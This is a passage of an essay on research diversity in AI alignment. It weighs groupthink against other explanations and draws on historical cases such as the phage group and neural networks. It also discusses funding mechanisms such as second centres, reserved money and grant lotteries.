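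Janis thought groupthink likely when a cohesive group had certain organisational faults: isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushed a preferred answer, members with similar backgrounds, and no settled procedure for weighing options. Stress made it worse, especially when members had little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's. He listed eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable and assume that their cause is moral. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some become self-appointed "mindguards", who protect the group from unwelcome information.

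Tests of the theory have produced mixed results. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers gave small teams a problem to solve under different kinds of leader. Teams whose leader stated a view early and discouraged discussion proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts, as Janis predicted, but how close the members were made no clear difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues found something similar in 1992 when they rated historical accounts of government decisions. Faults in organisation were associated with groupthink, while cohesion and stress were not. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and found little support for the full theory. They thought people accepted it largely because the stories were so good.

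The evidence for Janis's theory is strongest for its claims about leaders and procedures, and weakest for the popular version, in which people agree because they are friends. This matters for alignment because critics tend to start from the fact that many researchers in the field know each other socially.

### Five causes that look alike

Researchers may all work on the same few topics without any groupthink. They may be copying each other, as in an information cascade, or going where the jobs are. The field may have admitted only people who already agreed, or the evidence may favour those topics. These causes look alike from outside, but they leave different evidence behind.

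| Cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Groupthink | People hold doubts that they voice anonymously but not in meetings, and they overestimate how far others agree. |
| Imitation | People can name who else works on a topic but have few reasons of their own. Choices spread out when people must decide before seeing what others chose. |
| Career incentives | People say openly that another topic matters more than theirs, and move to it when they get secure money. |
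| Selection of like-minded recruits | Newcomers agree with the field when they arrive. The applicants it turned away do not. |
| Justified convergence | Outsiders with no stake reach the same view from the same evidence, and insiders change theirs when the evidence changes. |

Several causes can operate together, and they have different remedies. An anonymous vote would help against groupthink but do nothing about career incentives, since everybody already admits the problem. Long grants would help with incentives but do little about selection, because the recipients would have the same ideas as before.

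Selection is the easiest to study, since the training programmes keep records. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an optional test for its summer 2026 intake, in which applicants assessed an invented research direction. About 394 of the roughly 600 applicants who had reached the third stage for empirical projects took it. The test may pick out people with good judgement or people who share the mentors' judgement, and it is impossible to tell which from a score. MATS could find out more by tracking what applicants who scored badly achieve elsewhere.

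### What researchers say when asked

A 2024 survey gives some evidence against the simplest groupthink explanation. The company AE Studio questioned more than a hundred alignment researchers, and few thought that current research was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrives. A group with an illusion of invulnerability would be unlikely to answer this way. AE Studio also asked people to predict how others in the community would answer, which is a good test for false unanimity. Some of the predictions were far off, but people can misjudge their colleagues' views because they have never asked about them, so wrong predictions alone do not show that anyone felt pressure to keep quiet.

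A 2025 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. They rated the evaluation and security of interacting AI systems among the more promising. If specialists call a topic promising but the big conferences still accept only a handful of papers on it, career incentives or a lack of good methods explain the neglect better than a shared failure to see its value. The survey is only modest evidence for this, because the sample was small and rating a topic highly doesn't commit anyone to working on it.

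*TASTE* contains a better test than either survey. Before any discussion, researchers' preferences between proposals agreed with their colleagues' only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. If the field had selected people for identical taste, they would have agreed much more often. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only confident judgements.

Agreement probably rose after discussion in the study by Baig and colleagues because talking corrected mistakes, rather than because people conformed. Four researchers assessed each set of proposals and talked in two separate pairs, and agreement was always measured between one pair and the other. If people had merely given way to their partner, there is no reason why they should have moved closer to two people they had not spoken to. The transcripts also include cases where somebody had misread a proposal. However, both pairs might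 have fallen back on the same conventional opinions, and part of the increase came from dropping unconfident judgements. The test covered only experiments, so it can't show whether researchers share a prejudice against theory.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

The most direct charge of conformity concerns a neighbouring field, existential risk studies, which examines threats to humanity's survival and has supplied alignment research with many of its arguments, people and donors. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that one outlook, which they called the techno-utopian approach, dominated the field. It combines hopes for a technologically transformed humanity with a moral theory that gives enormous weight to future people. Few people hold these views. Cremer and Kemp thought the outlook's dominance had led the field to define its subject too narrowly, ignore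 established methods of risk assessment and consider dangerous remedies too readily.

Cremer then wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that when she and her co-author showed drafts to colleagues, some urged them not to publish, for fear that funders would take offence. She said they had lost friends and collaborators over the dispute. She called for donors to fund critical work, open up their decisions and break up the largest funding bodies.

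According to Cremer, some readers replied that the community was already diverse and welcomed criticism, and that no such approach existed, or at least that it didn't dominate. The forum's members read the criticism and debated it publicly at length, which a group suffering from groupthink would have tried to avoid. But a paper published despite warnings is no evidence about papers whose authors heeded them.

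Readers who advise an author to keep quiet for the good of the group act much like Janis's mindguards. But if the readers in Cremer's account mentioned money because they feared for their own grants or the author's, the cause was concentrated funding, which would have the same effect among people who disliked each other and disagreed. Her account supports both explanations and comes from one side of a painful dispute. It also describes existential risk studies in 2021, when alignment was a smaller part of AI research and had fewer funders.

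An anonymous survey of alignment researchers could separate the two. It would ask whether they had dropped a criticism or a project in the past year, what they had expected to happen if they went ahead, and who they thought would object. It would need to include people who have left the field.

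## What do the historical cases recommend for alignment?

The early molecular biologists and cyberneticians are useful guides only if alignment researchers are in a similar position. That depends partly on whether alignment is preparadigmatic, which people in the field disagree about.

### Is alignment preparadigmatic?

In 2026 thirty people spent a month at AFFINE, a seminar on alignment theory. Its organisers believe that nobody can yet state the core problem of alignment satisfactorily, because people's concepts of mind, values and goals are too poor. They think researchers make steady progress on neighbouring problems, such as controlling moderately strong AI systems, because they can describe these in language borrowed from other sciences. They complain that hardly anyone sees the lack of adequate concepts as a reason to do more philosophy.

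Some alignment researchers reject the label "preparadigmatic". They come across it almost only on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the websites of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the field's money. They say many people already choose a framework and design something with it. They also find the label suspiciously convenient. If funders say they want preparadigmatic research, their grantees have a reason never to settle on a paradigm, and anyone who thinks the existing frameworks are all hopeless can skip reading about them. Flexner made a similar objection to Weaver's programme in 1934, arguing that scientists would shape their projects to fit the funder's scheme.

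Others accept the label but reject the lesson people draw from it, that researchers in a young field should spend much of their time explaining their frameworks to each other. Kuhn held that a paradigm wins by solving problems that the whole field considers urgent. On that view, alignment researchers would do better to find out which problems their rivals care about and solve one. Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar, for example, did much to unite students of electricity who had been arguing for years.

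Others would rather learn from complex engineering projects such as the Apollo programme. People in a young science may disagree about what counts as an explanation, but alignment researchers mostly agree on the goal, an AI system that is good for people, and disagree about how to reach it. Engineers often make progress by improving many parts separately and then combining them. If alignment works the same way, it is normal and even desirable for a central office to hand out the work.

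The comparison with engineering works for questions that people can test. Apollo's engineers could tell whether a rocket had reached orbit, but nobody has a test for whether a model smarter than its examiners is being honest. Researchers can agree on how often a model obeys harmful requests, so work on that question already looks like normal science. The historical cases are more relevant to the questions that nobody can yet test.

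Disagreement about proposals is weak evidence either way. Safety researchers in the *TASTE* study agreed only slightly more often than chance before they talked, but experts in mature fields also disagree. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a study in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' initial scores.

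### How alignment differs from the older fields

Biologists took until 1950 to understand dormant phages, but they had no deadline and the delay probably did no harm. Alignment researchers may have a deadline, although nobody knows when it is. Some have already changed what they do because they expect powerful AI sooner. AE Studio, a consulting company, had planned to spend its profits on brain-computer interfaces, partly to make people better at solving problems like alignment. It switched to working on alignment directly because it thought time was running out.

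Researchers also depend on AI companies for the models they study. Ellis isolated his first phage from Los Angeles sewage, and Lwoff needed nobody's permission to use a different bacterium. A group that wants to study the strongest AI models needs permission from the companies that own them, and it can lose access even if its ideas are independent.

Those companies also pay for much of the research on whether their own products are safe. Industry funding is common, and Wu and O'Connor cite figures showing that businesses fund 72% of American research and development. But they also recall that tobacco interests paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoke was a main cause of lung disease. Such research can be sound and still distort what the public believes, because the sponsor chose the question. AI companies have a similar incentive to study the problems they expect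 to solve, even if all their researchers are honest.

Finally, Weaver had to persuade physicists one at a time, whereas alignment researchers can now pay for AI agents by the hour. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the behaviour of an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it tested more than 50 methods and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score on the alignment tests. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released had closed 72%. Outsiders couldn't have run this experiment without access to the unfinished model.

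Cheap labour of this kind makes it easier to try an unfashionable idea, provided that a benchmark exists. AFFINE's organisers expect AI to remain much better at solving well-specified problems than at finding the right ones. If they are right, people who can pose good questions will be in short supply, and who chooses the questions will matter more than before.

### The historical record

| Case | Who chose | By what means | Gained | Missed | Who repaired it, and how long it took |
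|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study of bacteria before 1946 | Three separate communities | Training and standard methods | Knowledge of disease and of heredity in larger organisms | Sex in bacteria | Lederberg and Tatum, up to 38 years after it became feasible |
| Molecular biology | Weaver and a few officers | Project grants and instruments | Physicists and chemists working on biology | Biophysics as a discipline; more work on embryos | Embryologists carried on regardless; unknown for biophysics |
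| Phage group | Delbrück and colleagues | Seven standard viruses, a course, reputation | Comparable results; strong evidence that genes are DNA | Dormant viruses | Lwoff's group in Paris, about 5 years after the treaty |
| Macy conferences | The organisers and regular guests | Invitations | Ideas about feedback and computing spread to several sciences | A common language for cells, minds and societies | Nobody so far |
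| Neural networks | ARPA and the leaders of symbolic AI | Large grants and computers | Fast growth of symbolic AI | Training networks with several layers | Researchers in the 1980s, after about 20 years |
| Santa Fe Institute | The founders and their donors | Invitations and personal contacts | Many disciplines in one place | Laboratory experiments | Few institutes so far, after about 40 years |

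Centralised choice does not explain the delays by itself, because the shortest followed a deliberate decision to concentrate research and one of the longest occurred in a field where nobody was in charge. Lwoff worked differently from the phage group but stayed in touch with it, whereas the three communities that studied bacteria before 1946 shared the same mistaken assumption even though they were separate.

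These times are rough estimates. The 38-year figure depends on Zuckerman and Lederberg's judgement of what was feasible in 1908, and the five-year figure leaves out earlier doubts about lysogeny. Six well-known cases also can't show what usually happens. But even the fastest repair took five years, which is longer than some people think alignment researchers have.

### A second centre with different habits

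Lwoff's laboratory is the best argument for funding a second centre, but nobody set it up to correct Delbrück. In alignment, people have tried to create such differences between research centres on purpose.

In 2022 Conjecture, a company working on alignment, set up an incubator called Refine. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argued that the available mentors steered newcomers towards a few existing approaches, so Refine was meant to produce researchers with radically different ones. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, the organiser counted none of the five participants as a success. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't very different from established work. One was still developing an idea, one had moved into fieldbuilding, and one needed more training.

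The organiser mainly blamed recruitment and a lack of focus. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong), so the applicants were alike in many ways and unlikely to include a linguist or a sociologist. Five people are a tiny sample, and the organiser judged them only weeks after the programme ended. All five said it had helped them more than what they would otherwise have done. But Lwoff had spent years on other organisms before he took up phages, and an incubator can hardly give people that kind of background in a few months.

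The PIBBSS fellowship, now run by an organisation called Principles of Intelligence, recruits people already trained in other fields. Nora and Dusan's *Retrospective* describes the 2023 programme, in which 18 fellows worked for three months, most of them with a mentor from alignment. Fellows were typically finishing a PhD or just past it. One used research on army ants to look for abilities that groups of language models have and single models lack. Another, a law professor, wrote about using liability law to make AI companies pay for the risks they create. Most fellows studied brains, evolution or other natural systems, and few studied social ones. According to PrincInt, the programme has since named economics and political theory among the fields it wants to recruit from.

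Nora and Dusan were assessing their own programme, but its projects do look more varied than the papers at machine learning conferences. It is less clear whether the variety lasts. PIBBSS reports that former fellows have gone on to Anthropic, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute, and to universities and new organisations. These employers gain people with different training, but fellows who join an established team may end up working on that team's questions.

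AE Studio instead looked for overlooked ideas it could build and test. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that about 15 people work on this full-time. The team prefers methods that make AI both safer and more capable. Companies would readily adopt such methods, but this preference leaves out ideas that make a model safer but less capable.

A proper second centre would need its own recruits, methods and access to models, as well as regular contact with the first. Resolution might become one, although Coefficient Giving provides most of the money for it and for much of the rest of the field. Setting up a new centre is hard even with a large grant, because hiring takes time and draws people from a small pool.

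### Money reserved for unfashionable work

Research on neural networks survived the 1970s because a few people in several countries found modest support for it. Wu and O'Connor propose that funders provide such support deliberately, by spending most of their money on the most promising work and reserving smaller amounts for the rest. Laboratories that would otherwise lose their funding would receive long grants.

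Some people need that security before they will explore. The organisers of the AFFINE seminar told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but they didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. It helped to tell them plainly that the goal was ambitious theory, not anything they could finish in a month. Participants gave the seminar high ratings, but the ratings didn't measure whether any of the theory was good.

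Even when funders set money aside for unusual work, reviewers may still favor conventional proposals. The European Commission created the European Research Council to fund risky, pioneering projects, but *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025) reports that applicants with a record of highly novel research were less likely to get its grants. Reviewers also gave lower scores to novel medical proposals in an experiment described in *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*.

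One possible remedy is the "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used a version since 2017. Wang tested the reasoning behind it on 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference had rejected. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer later received about as many citations as papers chosen at random. The papers with the best average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points above those with a lone supporter.

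On this evidence, a funder that wants more citations should simply fund the runners-up. But papers on subjects that many people already work on get more citations, so citations are a poor measure of what a field neglects. Wang also measured averages, while the case for golden tickets depends on rare successes. A reviewer with only one ticket might also use it more carefully than they would give a high score.

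If a funder reserves 10% of its budget for projects that are worth, on average, half as much as its usual ones, it gives up roughly 5% of its programme's value. That is worthwhile if the reserved money has more than a 5% chance of finding a direction that would add as much value as the whole programme.

### What happened when funders drew lots

None of the older fields used lotteries to award grants, so the argument for them comes from simulations such as Avin's and from recent trials. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany began a trial in 2017 in a programme that gave grants of up to €120,000 for risky ideas. In each round, a jury picked the best 15 to 20 proposals, and the foundation drew the same number by lot from all the eligible ones. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, on the foundation's own website, that 60% of projects in each group led to publications. Women's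 share of the grants rose from one in six to one in four.

This is encouraging, but the programme funded only 183 projects, some of them before the lottery began, so the comparison could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points. Producing at least one publication is also a low standard for a project.

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has awarded small grants by lottery among good applications since 2022. According to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, and the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. A lottery may therefore bring in people who had assumed a panel would reject them, which matters if questions go unstudied because nobody proposes them. The academy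 has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how the research turned out.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to award funding since 2013, which let researchers compare winners with losers who differed only by luck. HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, describes the results for 88 people followed for nearly four years on average. The winners published 0.95 times as many papers as the losers, with a plausible range of 0.67 to 1.39. The study was too small to settle whether the funding made a difference, and it did not test whether a lottery chooses better than a panel.

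Lotteries can also save work if they are held before applicants write full proposals. A German foundation that funds innovation in university teaching received 6,033 short expressions of interest in 2024. It drew 500 by lot, asked only those applicants for full proposals, and funded 152 after review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that the process cost €4.2 million in working time and would have cost €13.1 million without the lottery. The estimate relies on people's own reports of how long the work took and how likely they would have been to write a full proposal without the lottery.

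An Austrian scheme called 1000 Ideas, which used a lottery, provides some evidence that lotteries suit risky research. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* reports that citation counts varied more among the scheme's projects than among ordinary Austrian grants. A funder looking for rare successes should want that spread, but the lottery may not have caused it, because the scheme also asked for unconventional ideas.

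*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a lottery can pick a weaker proposal over a clearly better one. Wang's rejected papers show that this loss can be real, since the runners-up gathered more citations than a random draw would have. Wu and O'Connor suggest a weighted lottery, which gives preferred proposals better odds without excluding the others. None of these trials shows that a lottery found an important line of work that a panel would have refused.

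### Exceptions to the standard, and an end date

Everyone who agreed to the phage treaty gained from it, but it also led them to overlook dormant viruses. A modern version could keep the shared standard and ask each group to devote some effort to work outside it. For example, alignment researchers who test a method on common benchmarks could also try it on an unusual model or in a setting nobody had prepared for. Anthropic did something similar when it checked its agents' methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Such checks catch methods that work only on the standard tests, but they won't reveal a question that no test covers.

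Nobody seems to have compared fields that require such exceptions with fields that don't. The exceptions cost little money, but they make results harder to interpret. If a method fails on an unusual model, researchers can't immediately tell whether the cause is a flaw in the method or an oddity of the model.

A fixed end date for a dominant programme has less support. Outsiders published more in a subfield after its leading scientist died, which suggests that they also move in when a dominant group leaves. The Rockefeller Foundation left molecular biology without obvious damage, but federal agencies were ready to take over. When the air force stopped funding von Foerster's laboratory, no other funder replaced it and the group broke up. An end date would therefore need either another funder ready to take over or several years' notice, and staff might still leave early. An end date ten years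 away would also be too late if AI changes the world within a few years. A funder could instead set a date to compare its main programme with outside alternatives and move money if one looks better.

### The case for concentration

All these arrangements need skilled people, and alignment has few to spare. By one count, about 620 people work full-time on technical AI safety. Good mentors are even scarcer, as the organisers of both AFFINE and PIBBSS complain. Refine's organiser stopped running it partly because the time would be better spent on research. If a research direction needs 20 people to make progress, 60 people divided among ten directions may make no progress on any of them.

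Concentration also makes results comparable, as it did under the phage treaty. And a strong patron can fund work that committees would not, as ARPA did for early AI.

Weak projects use up reviewers' time as well as grant money, and if people keep defending them after the evidence no longer supports them, the field stays divided. Wu and O'Connor, for example, see no reason to fund more disagreement about whether people are warming the climate. Companies can also exploit a long scientific dispute to delay regulation. An AI company that wanted to avoid a rule might benefit from lasting disagreement among safety researchers.

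A shortage of time may be the best reason to concentrate research on a few directions. In Rosenstock and colleagues' simulation of 100 doctors, those who heard only from two neighbours were slightly more reliable than those who all shared their results, but took about a hundred times as long. With a tight deadline, hardly anyone would choose the slower group. Refine's organiser similarly said that training people to find new directions leaves the hard questions to the next generation. That may be wise when there is plenty of time to solve the problem.

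### What each side has to believe

A calculation with invented figures shows how beliefs about time and about the current agendas combine. Suppose that if the current agendas are on the right track, alignment researchers have a 60% chance of success when everyone works on those agendas and a 57% chance when a fifth of the effort goes elsewhere. If the current agendas are on the wrong track, only the alternatives can succeed, and they have a 20% chance if there is time for them to mature.

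Someone who gives the current agendas a 50% chance of being on the right track should spread the effort if the chance of having enough time is above 15%. At 80%, the threshold rises to 60%. At 90%, it is better to concentrate the effort however much time there is, because the alternatives would rarely be needed.

Concentrating effort on the current agendas is therefore right if there is good reason to trust them, or if new approaches will almost certainly arrive too late. A short expected deadline alone does not justify it. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of running out of time should still put some effort into other approaches unless they are more than about 77% confident in the current agendas.

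How discoveries depend on each other also matters. If one good experiment can decide between two approaches, a field needs little diversity. But Wu and O'Connor describe problems in which the best method available today leads to a dead end, and researchers can reach a better one only by first working with worse ones. A field with such a problem has to keep supporting methods that are plainly inferior for now. Researchers usually can't tell beforehand which kind of problem they have.

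The five arrangements take different amounts of time. A second centre needs years to develop different habits, and an end date works only if the field lasts long enough to reach it. A funder can reserve money this year for unusual researchers already at work, and can tell automated researchers to try methods outside the published literature. Anyone who thinks time is short and the current agendas are probably wrong should start with those two. They should also value anything that slows the arrival of dangerous AI, since it gives the alternatives more time to develop.
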